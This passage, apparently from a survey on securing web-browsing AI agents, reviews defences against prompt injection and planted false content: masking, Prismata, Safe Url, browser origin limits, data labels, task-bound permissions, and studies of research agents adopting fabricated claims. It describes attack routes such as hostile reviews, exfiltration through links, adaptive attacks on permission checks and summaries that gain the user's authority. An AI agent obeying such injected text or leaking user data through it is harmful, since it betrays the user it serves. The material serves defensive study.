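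It is less clear how well this works for an agent that searches the open web. A few WebArena sites, whose operations someone can list in advance, are close to the best case. Piet and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks need open-ended exploration or involve sites with no trustworthy list of operations. An agent with a fixed plan can't carry out a request to read an email from the boss and follow its instructions, because the email has to supply the actions. A deep-research agent has a milder form of this problem. A fixed program can fetch ten pages and extract answers from them, but it can't follow an unexpected lead on the third page unless the planner allowed for one. Wang and colleagues' criticism that tests neglect context-dependent tasks seems to apply here, because a benchmark in which no task needs replanning can't measure what an agent loses by being unable to replan.

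### Untrusted Content Masking

Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, let the planner see the live page with parts of it hidden. A browser stores a page as a tree of elements, the document object model (DOM). The tree usually shows which elements hold reviews, comments or advertisements, because site developers put these in separate containers with descriptive names. Before the planner sees the page, software replaces the content of each of those elements with a labelled placeholder. The planner still sees the menus, buttons and layout, and it can choose its actions one at a time as usual.

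For many tasks, the planner doesn't need the hidden text. An agent filtering a shop's clothes by size, for example, never needs the reviews. When the planner does need something hidden, it sends a quarantined model a question about a specific placeholder and specifies the type of answer. The allowed types are true or false, a whole number, a decimal number, a date, or one option from a list. Software checks that the answer fits the type, and the planner receives only the answer, not the quarantined model's reasoning. A forum post that claims the session has expired and gives a fake login address may confuse the quarantined model, but neither the claim nor the address can reach the planner.

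Nikolić and colleagues tested masking on ten websites they built, including a bank, a shop, a forum and a job board. Each site had ten tasks, half of which required hidden content. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completed about as many tasks with masking as without it. The cost per task with masking was 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost without it, depending on the model and the type of task. About 15% of tasks cost less with masking, which the researchers attribute to less clutter on the page.

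They also masked a working copy of GitLab and gave the agents 41 kinds of task from WebArena. The agents solved most of them but gave up on four kinds because the answer was free text, such as the name of a project's main contributor. For such tasks, the quarantined model may return text if the user reads and approves it first. With that option the masked agents did as well as undefended ones, but security in those cases depends on the user's attention. Chow and colleagues separately compared masking with their own system, Baya, on GitLab. Masking completed 75.3% of tasks, 17.6 percentage points fewer than Baya, and took longer. However, it needs much less preparation per site.

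For the security test, Nikolić's team strengthened the WASP attacks because the originals no longer worked on recent models. They changed the user's task so that the agent had to read the text containing the injection before deciding what to post, and they had another model revise the attacks that failed. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 17% of the time with no defence, 8% with a warning in the prompt, and 0% with masking. This is weak evidence by itself, because the test had only twelve attacker goals and the success rate without a defence was only 17%. The better argument for masking is that its design leaves no route for text to reach the planner.

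That argument holds only if every untrusted element has the right label. When the researchers deliberately left only the element containing the injection unmasked, attacks succeeded 6% of the time, about as often as with the prompt warning. A site's owner could supply the labels, and 15 to 30 selection rules per site were enough for the three sites the team labelled by hand.

For sites without labels, a language model inferred them from the page's structure after all text had been removed, so that the text couldn't influence the labelling. In the reported results, the model missed no categories of untrusted element on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab. Automatic labels therefore make masking practical on far more sites, but with errors at that rate, masking no longer guarantees that untrusted text is kept from the model that chooses actions.

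### Prismata

Prismata, also from UC Berkeley, needs no labels or other work from site owners. It controls what the agent can read and click. For each button, link and form field, a model decides whether the user's task requires it. The model is given only the task, the element and the chain of elements that contain it, up to the root of the page, so a malicious review elsewhere on the page can't affect the decision. A second procedure works down the same chain one layer at a time. If it finds a sign of third-party content, such as a heading that reads "Reviews", it marks everything inside as untrusted before reading any of it. Ordinary software then removes or disables elements according to these decisions and rejects any action on those elements.

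This works only if attackers' text rarely lies on the chain that leads to a button. To check this, Villa and Tan used language models to identify untrusted content on a sample of 5,664 pages. Of the 90,408 pieces found, only 1.2% contained anything that an agent could click or fill in, and in all but 94 cases some structural sign came first.

Prismata doesn't separate the planner from page text as strictly as masking does. If the task requires reviews, the planner reads them in full but can't use the controls inside them. An injected instruction may therefore reach the planner, which might try to obey it. However, the task usually doesn't need the action the instruction asks for, such as resetting a password, so Prismata has disabled it. A shopping agent does need the buy button, though, and Villa and Tan don't try to stop fake reviews that steer a purchase.

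Prismata was tested mainly against three kinds of malicious pop-up. Attacks succeeded 85.5% of the time without Prismata and 0.7% with it. Under attack, the agent completed 4.5% of its tasks without Prismata and 23.0% with it. When there was no attack, Prismata reduced the completion rate from 29.9% to 26.6%, a loss of about one in nine of the tasks the agent could otherwise do. Inference costs rose by nearly half, even with heavy reuse of earlier decisions. Pop-ups are probably an easy case for this design, because few tasks need them and Prismata can delete them. Text that the agent must read to do its task would be a harder test.

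### How much a restricted answer can carry

The masking guarantee depends on answers that are too narrow to hold an instruction, and it is possible to calculate how narrow they are. An answer with N possible values can distinguish at most N cases, so it carries at most

log₂ N

bits. A yes-or-no answer carries 1 bit, and a choice from ten options carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3. If the planner asks q questions and each answer carries at most b bits, there are at most 2^(qb) possible sets of answers, which is q × b bits in total. This remains true when the planner chooses each question in the light of earlier answers. If everything else stays fixed, including the model's random choices, an attacker who fully controls the quarantined model can therefore push the planner into at most 2^(qb) different courses of action.

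Nikolić's system allows at most five questions about each hidden element and at most ten options in a list. Five yes-or-no answers carry 5 bits, or 32 combinations. Five choices from ten options carry about 16.6 bits, or 100,000 combinations. Other types of answer can carry more. A single whole number between 0 and 1,000,000 carries almost 20 bits, and a single date between the years 1 and 9999 carries almost 22. The question limit also applies to each comment separately, so an attacker who has written several can convey more information.

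For comparison, a random address of 20 letters and digits contains about 103 bits. Five choices from a list can't convey such an address, which helps explain why the attacker in case A can't use these answers to get card details sent to a new destination. The planner also treats each answer as a reply to its own question, so nothing prompts it to decode a message from even a 22-bit date.

A page can still do harm with only a few bits. In the antivirus program above, if the shop lists ten products, `choice` carries about 3.3 bits, and those bits determine which product the program buys. If the only choice were whether to pay, one bit would be enough to determine the outcome.

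Nikolić and colleagues found a similar case when they looked for ways to attack their own system on GitLab. The user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a project called "dotfiles". The planner can't read the project names, so it asks whether each project in turn is the right one and acts on the first yes. A single false yes gives the colleague access to the wrong project. The researchers suggest asking about all the projects at once and treating two positive answers as a sign of tampering. Willison describes another design in which a single yes or no also decides what the agent does with a document. A sub-agent reads each file and answers whether it is one of this month's invoices, and the agent sends each file that gets a yes to the accounts department.

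Some systems nevertheless treat small answers as safe. FIDES, which separates two models and tracks values as CaMeL does, has an option that lets yes-or-no answers and short lists pass a policy check because their possible influence is limited. Garby and colleagues note that its designers left this option off in their own evaluation. They also show how small leaks add up in CaMeL. Whether the policy blocked a run can depend on a secret, which reveals one bit of it. The software around CaMeL's interpreter retries failed runs without tracking this leak, so an attacker can repeat the process until the whole secret is revealed. A four-digit PIN would take 14 bits. Here the information flows out of the agent, but the total is still q × b, with no limit on q.

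The harm an attacker can do with a few bits depends on the options available. If the options come from a reputable shop's catalogue, the worst result is a poor antivirus program. If the planner compiled them from the pages it was researching, one could be malware. Nikolić's team tell the planner to use lists only for options it already knows, which helps in both respects. A false answer in the right format still passes every check of this kind.

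### Hostile comments and hostile pages

The masking guarantee holds only if the site's owner is honest, because the software hides what third parties wrote but shows the planner what the owner wrote. The guarantee covers a hostile comment on an honest site but not a hostile page, whose owner can put an injection in an ordinary heading. In the antivirus example, the attacker controls the whole page, so the planner would read all of it, including the instruction in case A.

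Baya and Prismata rest on similar assumptions. Piet and colleagues argue that website owners have little incentive to attack their own users because doing so would damage their reputation. That is plausible for a bank or a large shop, but not for the owner of a scam page like the one in Zscaler's study, who has no reputation to lose.

Nikolić and colleagues reply that any guarantee depends on trusting something, and that assuming a site's owner is honest is a modest requirement. They add that visiting a malicious site is unsafe anyway, because the page can do harm as soon as it loads. They cite an estimate that half of all internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, most of which belong to established organisations. A browser or its user could keep an allow-list of trusted domains. The agent would then use masking on those sites and heuristic defences, such as trained resistance and filters,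 everywhere else.

This is a good answer for an agent that spends its time on a few well-known services, but it is less convincing for one that follows search results. The time people spend on a site is a poor guide to whether a research agent will read it, and the page with the answer is often on a small site, like the one that carried Germain's hot-dog article. The allow-list doesn't protect the agent on such pages, so it has only the defences that sometimes fail. The point about loading also matters less for an agent that fetches a page's text without running its scripts.

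A stricter policy would treat all text on pages outside the allow-list as untrusted. CaMeL already treats retrieved text this way, so it doesn't need an honest owner. The planner couldn't navigate such a page, but reading a review requires no navigation. The antivirus agent could use a masked view of the shop and ask a quarantined model restricted questions about the ten review pages. The attacker in case A could then not instruct the planner, but the attacker in case B could still try to influence which of the shop's ten products the agent chooses.

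## Letting the agent read but restricting what it may do afterwards

An agent can read every page in full and still do only limited damage if software outside the model restricts what it does afterwards. The antivirus agent could then follow an unexpected lead on the third page, which a planner that never sees page text can't do. Developers who favour this approach assume that some page will eventually mislead the agent.

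OpenAI argues for restricting what an agent may do by comparing it to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. The employer wants refunds to go to customers with a real complaint, but some of the strangers the worker deals with invent a missing payment or make threats. Training and rules help, but the employer still expects someone to fool the worker eventually. Other systems therefore flag likely phishing emails and cap the refunds a customer can receive, and the cap works even when the worker believes a lie. OpenAI recommends that developers ask which controls a human in the same position would have, and then build those controls around the agent.

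In 2025, outside researchers reported to OpenAI a prompt injection written as a friendly email about a company restructuring. In testing, it worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails. A limit on the agent's actions doesn't depend on detecting such an attack, so it applies to both injected instructions and false claims, provided the harm would come from an action the limit covers.

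### Sources, sinks and Safe Url

An attacker needs both a source, such as a web page that can influence the agent, and a sink, an action that can cause harm. A web agent can't work without sources, so this approach restricts the sinks. OpenAI aims to ensure that an agent never takes a dangerous action, or sends out sensitive information, silently or without safeguards.

Most of the attacks OpenAI sees try to make ChatGPT take secret information from a conversation and send it to a third party. An agent can do this by opening a link, because a web address can contain data and the server at that address receives it. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's training defeats most of these attempts. For the rest, OpenAI built Safe Url, which detects when a request would pass on something the assistant learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation,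 or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way to continue. The check covers navigation and bookmarks in the Atlas browser, and searches and navigation in deep research.

OpenAI's description gives no failure rate for Safe Url. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) provides some outside support for the general approach. The researchers found that system and network controls, such as a list of permitted domains, protected an agent considerably better than defences in its prompt, although they tested only one small model.

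### Limits on which websites an agent may use

Web browsers already keep sites apart through the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995. Code from one origin (the combination of protocol, host name and port in a web address) generally can't read or change content from another. A hostile page in one tab therefore can't read a bank's page in the next. But an agent that can read both tabs and type into either can carry information between them.

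For *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven agentic browsers at the University of Washington in January and February 2026. Four of them (ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet) read frames that a page had embedded from other sites. In Atlas, the researchers got a page to steal the contents of a frame inside it, and a frame to steal from the page around it, as a malicious advertisement might. The other three browsers met the conditions for the same theft, but the researchers found no injection that worked on them and didn't try sophisticated ones. OpenAI declined their report because it didn't include an end-to-end prompt injection.

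The study shows that these browsers had little to stop such a theft once an injection had worked, but it doesn't measure how often one would succeed. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that the same-origin policy is then only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection. At the other extreme, the model in Firefox's AI mode receives a page's text only when the user presses a button for a summary. The University of Washington describes Firefox as the least risky browser in the study and also the most limited.

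Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy to the agent. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes SOPGuard, which does this in an open-source browser. On its designers' own benchmark, SOPGuard cut violations of the policy to zero and increased running time by 2.07% to 5.79%.

Google announced a related system for Chrome in December 2025. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls indirect prompt injection the primary new threat to agentic browsers. According to CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome*, each task has a list of sites that the agent may only read and a list of sites where it may also act. The browser can keep data from any other site from reaching the model. A second Gemini model, the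 User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action against the user's goal and can veto it. TechCrunch's *Google details security measures for Chrome's agentic features* adds that the critic receives a description of the action but no page content, which makes it hard for a page to give it instructions.

For the antivirus purchase, the ten review pages would be read-only, and the agent could act only on the shop's site. The address in case A would be on neither list. Something has to compile the lists, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner find it unclear how Chrome decides which sites are relevant, or how well that decision resists malicious input. Compiling them is harder for an agent that finds its sources by searching, because nobody knows at the start which sites it will need.

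Meta's "Rule of Two", from October 2025, restricts combinations of abilities instead of sites. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of three abilities: processing untrusted input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise it. The antivirus agent needs all three, but a developer could split its work. One session would read the ten pages without access to the card, and a second, starting with an empty context, would buy the product the first chose. The attacker's text then never shares a context with the card details. But the product's name still passes from the first session to the second, so the split does not prevent case B.

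### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and keeps the label on whatever the agent derives from it. It can therefore distinguish a harmless message to a permitted site from one that contains the user's private correspondence, which a list of permitted sites can't do. Microsoft's FIDES applies this idea to agents that use tools. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains FIDES's labels and policies and adapts them to browsers.

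Each label has two parts. The integrity I is either trusted or untrusted, and the reader set R contains everyone who may see the data. For an email, the headers supply both: whether the mail system could authenticate the sender helps to determine the integrity, and the recipients are the permitted readers. When the agent combines two pieces of data, software combines their labels:

I = trusted, if I₁ and I₂ are both trusted; otherwise untrusted

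R = R₁ ∩ R₂

A summary of a public review and a private email is therefore untrusted, and only people allowed to read the email may see it. The agent's context also has a label, because anything in it may influence the next action. Once the agent reads a stranger's review, its context and every action it then chooses become untrusted. This is very cautious, because an action is labelled untrusted if the review could have affected it, even if it didn't.

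Before a tool runs, software checks the labels against two policies. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if neither the context nor the action's inputs contain untrusted information. The second allows data to go only to destinations in that data's reader set. If the planner read everything directly, the first policy would soon block most of the agent's useful actions, so FIDES combines labels with a quarantined model, as CaMeL does.

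These checks are only as reliable as the original labels. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgot to label it. The paper also notes that when a user pastes a stranger's text into a request, that text gets the user's authority.

### SPIDES

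FIDES needs tools that return labelled results and have known effects, but web pages have hardly any such labels, and a click can do almost anything. SPIDES instead starts from a list of sites whose operators the user trusts. These operators mark which parts of their pages contain visitors' text and state who may read any private parts. SPIDES treats all content from other sites as untrusted and public, whatever labels their owners provide. Masking, as Nikolić and colleagues designed it, fails if a site's owner is hostile, but SPIDES removes that weakness for sites not on the list.

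The planner sees variables in place of untrusted and private text. It can pass a variable to a quarantined model or open it, but opening it changes the label of the context for the rest of the run. What the agent may do next depends on the action and the site:

- Looking at a page is always allowed, and running code on one is always blocked.
- Clicking, navigating or submitting a form on a trusted site requires a trusted context and trusted inputs, because the user may have an account there.
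- On an untrusted site, the same actions need to satisfy only one of the two policies. So does typing into a form without submitting it, on any site.

If an action fails its check, SPIDES asks the user to approve it. Suppose the antivirus agent has opened ten public review pages and nothing private. It can open more review sites without asking because it has no secrets to leak, but its next click on the shop's site needs approval because its context is now untrusted. These rules are fairly permissive for a research agent, which mostly reads public pages.

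Zverev's team tested SPIDES on MicroNet, a set of 28 linked websites that they built, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed that whenever a model received untrusted text, the attacker chose its output. The results therefore don't depend on how persuasive an attack is or how well a model resists it. No attack succeeded against SPIDES with any of five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Against SOPGuard, 53.2% to 73.2% of attacks succeeded, and against masking, 4.6% to 6.8% did. SOPGuard doesn't restrict movement within a single site, so an attacker could get the agent to post private account details in a public comment on the same site. Masking failed when false data came back through the restricted answers.

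SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model, and more than masking on all five models. It completed the most tasks of any method on two models, partly because it hid login details from the main model, which avoided some refusals by the provider's safety filters. On the other three, either SOPGuard or the undefended agent completed the most.

These are good results, but the zero depends on two assumptions. The first is that website operators supply correct labels, which Zverev and colleagues acknowledge is a burden but compare to the accessibility information that many sites already publish. The second is an ideal user who approves every harmless request and rejects every unsafe one. SPIDES asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard, so it relied heavily on this user's decisions.

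### Permissions that follow the task

Another way to restrict an agent is to allow only the actions it needs to carry out the user's request. In Progent, a model reads the request and writes a list of permitted tools, with constraints on their inputs. Ordinary software then checks every tool call against this list. An agent asked to summarise last month's spending would not be allowed to transfer money.

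*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes a check that also restricts which source may fill each part of an action. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the result in a named code repository. The PDFs may supply the contents of the tables and perhaps the text of the report, but only the user may supply the name of the repository. If hidden text in a PDF names a different repository, the check blocks the call because that name doesn't match any words in the user's request. The permission covers one report and expires after use, and later steps can narrow but not widen it.

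Zheng and colleagues' system, IntentCap, accepted no unsafe action among 3,746 security-sensitive events replayed from existing benchmarks. When the researchers removed the distinction between sources, it accepted 94% of the events that it should have refused. These tests used only recorded events, and the researchers leave live and adaptive attacks to future work.

The antivirus purchase also shows a problem with the rule. The user supplies the card, the $60 limit and the type of product, but leaves the choice of product to the agent. The agent can't buy anything if only the user may supply the product's name, but if the name may come from review pages, it may also come from the attacker's page.

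### Attackers who know the restrictions

Nasr and colleagues showed that filters with excellent scores on fixed attacks failed against attackers who had studied the filters. Narisetty and colleagues argue that researchers have also tested restrictions on actions mostly against fixed attacks, and that confidence in them is premature. In June 2026 they tested Progent with an adaptive attack. An attacker cannot persuade a fixed check, but Progent has a weaker spot because it lets a model update the list of permissions during a task. Their attack presented the harmful action to this model as a routine step that the user had already authorised.

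On three AgentDojo suites, Progent reduced the standard attack's success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time against Progent. Under attack, Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about fifteen times as many model calls per task.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. The test used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a single hand-written attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the polite wording aimed at the permission-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey, so the low figure may partly reflect a poor attack. Their company builds products on this kind of defence, and the work hasn't been peer reviewed.

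*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a somewhat broader test of a system that checks, just before a tool runs, where each input came from and whether each effect is authorised. The system had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons across eight benchmarks and tied for lowest in 14. A small adaptive search for ways to cause unauthorised effects failed on all 30 targets. If the true success rate of such attacks were 9.5%, 30 independent attempts would all fail about one time in twenty, so the result doesn't rule out a modest success rate. The tested version is also looser than the one the paper's proofs cover, because it can restore a call after one of its checks has flagged it for blocking.

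In both adaptive tests, the attacker tried to make the agent take actions the user hadn't authorised. Neither tested whether an attacker can succeed using only actions the agent has permission to take, which Narisetty and colleagues name as their next question. Case B is an attack of that kind.

### Labels lost in summaries and memory

When an agent's software compacts a long conversation into a summary, a label on the attacker's page doesn't automatically carry over to a summary sentence drawn from that page. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* that such a sentence can even gain the user's authority. In the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, the summary took the place of a user message at all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded. Software that derives permissions from "the user's request" then treats the summary as though the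 user had written it.

In one example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March. A transaction record contains an instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because the user's question doesn't require one. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. Progent writes new permissions from the summary, and these allow exactly one transfer, to the attacker's account.

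Across 100 pairs of tasks and attacks, with a small model writing the summaries, attacks succeeded after compaction in 31 cases with Progent and 33 with no defence. To isolate the cause, Fei and colleagues tested the same kind of summary in two positions. It led to permissions that allowed the attacker's action in 17 of 30 cases when placed in the user's position, and in none of 28 when placed in a tool result. Progent normally writes its permissions once per session, but the researchers had it write them afresh for each request because the agent completed only 7 of 60 follow-up tasks with a single set, compared with 41 of 60 with fresh ones.

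More capable models write safer summaries. They usually marked injected instructions as suspicious, but they rarely marked false data. In one test, the user had named the account for a rent payment, and a notice from the attacker stated a different account as fact. Permissions written from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one permission-writing model and 59% with another, while permissions written from the user's own words never allowed it.

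Fei and colleagues prove that no improvement in the summaries can fully solve this. Suppose a record with an account number comes either from a legitimate source or from an attacker, and that the software sees only text, with no reliable mark of who wrote it. Let p_L be the probability that it allows the payment when the source is legitimate, and p_A the probability when the attacker wrote the record. Then

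p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A),

where P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of everything the software reads in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The reason is simple. For any particular text, the software's chance of allowing the payment is the same whoever wrote it, so its average behaviour can differ only as far as the texts themselves differ. If the attacker copies the format and style of genuine notices perfectly, the distance is 0, and software that accepts 90% of genuine notices also accepts 90% of forgeries.

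Their remedy keeps the user's words separate. The software adds a cryptographic tag to each user message on arrival and carries the tagged message through compaction unchanged. The permission-writing model receives either the complete list of these messages in order or nothing, while the agent continues to work from the summary. With this gate in place, no attacker action went through in 40 attacked runs, and all eight adaptive attacks failed. An attacker who tampers with the record can still make the gate refuse everything. The bound above still applies to any value the user lets a document supply, such as the name of the best antivirus program.

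Long-term memory causes similar problems across sessions. Near the end of their experiments, Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Comet which animals a fictional Alice liked. It combined answers from pages they had visited on different sites. One hostile page could have added a false entry to that list without giving the agent any instructions. Roesner thinks the agents that mixed information this way were probably revising and compressing their memory. The researchers also describe a more serious possibility. An agent could recognise a fake bank page as phishing when it visits, but later give the user the page's phone number because its memory no longer records where the number came from.

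### Asking the user

Nearly every system in this section asks the user when its rules don't determine whether to allow an action. Narisetty and colleagues point out that asking is hard to avoid when untrusted text has to cause an action, as when an agent adds a meeting proposed in an email to the calendar. The user can sometimes tell that the action is what they wanted.

But people aren't reliable at this. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research in which users often failed to notice or act on security warnings and became less careful when prompted frequently. At SPIDES's average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, someone who gives an agent ten tasks a day would face about 18 requests, nearly all of them harmless. The ideal user in that experiment examined every request, but a real user may stop reading them, and the guarantee then fails in the cases the software couldn't decide by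 itself.

Fewer prompts would reduce fatigue, but even an attentive user can only judge a request by the information it contains. Safe Url shows the user what information is about to be sent, and anyone who sees their card number going to an unfamiliar address has good reason to refuse. A request to approve the purchase of a named antivirus program for $49 is much harder to assess, because the user asked the agent to compare the products to avoid doing it themselves and knows no more about the program than they did at the start.

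### What the restrictions protect in the antivirus purchase

In case A, several restrictions protect the card details even if the attacker's page completely persuades the agent. Safe Url can detect that information from the conversation is about to be sent out. Under SPIDES, only the user and the shop may read the card number, so sending it anywhere else after reading the page requires approval. Chrome's lists would exclude the attacker's site. An attacker has to defeat the software or get the user to agree, and either is harder than finding wording that persuades a model.

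None of this stops the purchase in case B, which costs no more than $60 and breaks no rule. Chrome requires approval for purchases, according to *Google explains how Chrome secures agentic AI features with human oversight guardrails*, but the user has little basis for refusing this one.

The $60 cap is also less useful here than the cap on refunds in OpenAI's comparison. An employer spreads the loss from a few false refunds over thousands of customers, whereas this user is buying one antivirus program and will then rely on it. The cap also doesn't limit the attacker's total gain. If a thousand agents read the page and each spends the full $60, the attacker's product brings in $60,000.

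A deep-research agent that only writes a report may have no actions to restrict. Narisetty and colleagues note that controls on actions don't stop a poisoned document from producing a misleading summary. The user reads the false claim and acts on it where the software cannot intervene. To prevent that, or the bad purchase in case B, the agent must find out whether the laboratory ever tested the product.

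## Making the agent check a page's claims before relying on them

A careful buyer who reads that an unfamiliar antivirus program won a laboratory test looks up the laboratory. If its website lists no such test and no other source mentions one, the buyer rejects the product. An agent with the same habits would only need to notice that nothing independent supports the claim on the attacker's page in case B, even if it didn't recognise the page as malicious.

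An agent that chooses a product from reviews has to believe some of them. Nobody can specify in advance which pages it should believe, so the agent has to decide by looking for independent confirmation and noticing when sources conflict.

People already exploit assistants that don't check a page's claims. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an investigation into paid services that published promotional articles for a nonexistent smart wristband. Several AI assistants later recommended the wristband as a top choice.

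### One false article among thousands

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *The Synthetic Web*, tested whether agents check a page's claims before relying on them. They had a language model generate four small imitation internets of about twenty sites each, with thousands of linked articles and a known set of true facts. They made 43% of the sites low in credibility. They dropped any question that a strong model could answer without searching, so the agents had to rely on what they read. The agents could search and read almost without limit before answering and stating their confidence.

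In the adversarial condition, software put one extra article at the top of the results of the agent's first search. The article made detailed false claims about the question, with invented statistics or studies to support them. All the true articles were still available. Each model answered 587 questions ten times in each condition, for a total of 5,870 queries per condition.

| Model | Accuracy without the false article | Accuracy with it | Average tool calls without it | Average tool calls with it |
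|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 6.45 | 6.61 |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 3.88 | 4.23 |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 1.83 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 1.14 | 1.13 |

People who tried a sample of the questions scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. The correct answers could therefore still be found, although the sample was small and came from only one of the four internets.

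GPT-5's accuracy fell by more than two thirds, yet it hardly searched or read any more than before. Its stated confidence stayed high, and the average gap between that confidence and its accuracy grew from about 30 to 64 percentage points, so a developer can't rely on low stated confidence to trigger extra checks. More searching doesn't guarantee a better answer either. In one run, GPT-5 made 162 tool calls to build a timeline of regulations and still got the order wrong.

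Shah and Ozgur suspect that models treat the top result as the strongest evidence. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the false article always came first and was also detailed and tailored to the question. The prompt also included no advice on judging sources, so the results show what these models do by default. A carefully designed agent might do better.

### Results for newer models

GPT-5 was the newest model in that test, and several generations have followed it. Yu and colleagues tested some later models by putting six copies of a model together and ordering one to promote an invented claim, such as a pop group gaining a nonexistent member. The promoter sent messages to the others and published articles on a simulated web. The other five could search that web, exchange messages and keep notes. In each of ten rounds, they reported whether they accepted the claim, rejected it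 or were uncertain.

When the researchers asked about the 540 claims without showing any of this evidence, GPT-5.5 accepted 2.6% of them and the two Claude models less than 1%. By the tenth round, average acceptance was 35.1% for Claude Sonnet 5, 39.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 50.4% for GPT-5.5. Most of the older and open models did worse, and Qwen3-32B averaged 94.5%. The original pages on the simulated web never mentioned the invented things, so no source contradicted the promoter. A careful agent would have had to notice that every article about the claim came from the promoter or from someone the promoter had convinced.

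The newer models accepted a much smaller share of claims when a weaker model promoted them. When Qwen3-8B, a small open model, promoted a sample of 100 claims, Opus 5 accepted 10.0% and GPT-5.5 accepted 30.6%. But an attacker can choose a stronger model.

These beliefs also affected later advice. When asked for three recommendations in the relevant category, GPT-5.5 included the invented entry in 35.5% of its answers and Opus 5 in 15.3%. When the agents could search again before answering, the rates fell only to 30.1% and 13.1%. This is close to case B, and it suggests that a second search helps little if it returns the same false articles.

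### False conclusions in research reports

A deep-research agent reads many more pages than an agent answering a single question, so it should have more chances to catch a false one. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* with 100 report-writing tasks. For each task, they invented a conclusion, checked by hand that it was false, and generated documents arguing for it. One set of documents described a nonexistent feature of a chemistry program and reported that 92% of research groups had adopted it. The documents contained no instructions to the agents. The researchers added them to the agents' search results without publishing them online.

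The tests covered two open-source research frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models. Reports counted as adopting the false conclusion only if they endorsed it, not if they only mentioned or refuted it. No report adopted it when there were no false documents. An average of 54.7% did with one false document, and 61.0% did with three.

Adoption depended heavily on when the agent encountered the documents. It averaged 40.5% when they appeared in the first search results, 44.2% when they appeared during the research, and 85.5% when they arrived after the last search, just before the agent wrote its report. Honest pages read later can apparently contradict or displace a false one. The owner of a web page usually can't control when an agent reads it, so 85.5% is probably not typical of the open web. Still, the result suggests that developers should make an agent check whatever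 it finds in its last search before it starts writing.

The position of the false documents in a list of results made almost no difference. Mean adoption was 66.2% when they were at the front and 64.5% when they were at the back. This suggests that rank alone does not explain Shah and Ozgur's results, although the two studies used different agents and models.

A low adoption rate doesn't always indicate good judgement, because an agent may simply have missed the false documents. Since no report adopted the false conclusion without seeing one, Zhu and colleagues could split the rate into two factors:

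adoption rate = (share of tasks in which the agent retrieved a false document) × (share of those tasks in which it adopted the conclusion).

With Intern-S1-Pro, WebThinker retrieved false documents in 72% of tasks and adopted their conclusion in 76.4% of those, or 55% of all tasks. DeerFlow retrieved them in 94% of tasks and adopted the conclusion in 80.9% of those, or 76% of all tasks. Most of WebThinker's advantage came from retrieving false documents less often. With Qwen3.5-397B, both frameworks retrieved them in nearly every task, but WebThinker adopted the conclusion in 51.0% of those tasks and DeerFlow in 61.9%. More capable models weren't consistently harder to mislead. DeepSeek-V4 Pro had the highest general intelligence score of the three models and also the highest adoption rate in WebThinker.

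### What makes a page persuasive to a model

Zhu and colleagues varied the publisher and style of documents that reached the same false conclusion. Mean adoption of that conclusion was 61.0% when the document came from a prestigious-sounding institution, 57.7% for a middling one and 46.2% for an obscure one. Style had a larger effect. Adoption was 61.0% for documents that looked like research papers, 53.0% for blogs, 44.0% for news articles and 37.5% for social media posts. The styles also differed in length, with the claims in a post condensed to a few sentences, so some of the gap may come from the amount of invented evidence rather than the format.

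The researchers ran separate tests on Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product from Google. The styles ranked in the same order, from 54% adoption for papers to 28% for posts, but the publisher mattered much more. Adoption was 54% for prestigious institutions, 46% for middling ones and 8% for obscure ones. The number of documents also mattered more, and adoption rose from 27% with one to 54% with three. Because the team couldn't alter Google's search results, they supplied the documents through Gemini's interface for local sources and left its online search on. An agent may reasonably give more weight to material from its own user than to a page it found, so these rates may be too high for web pages.

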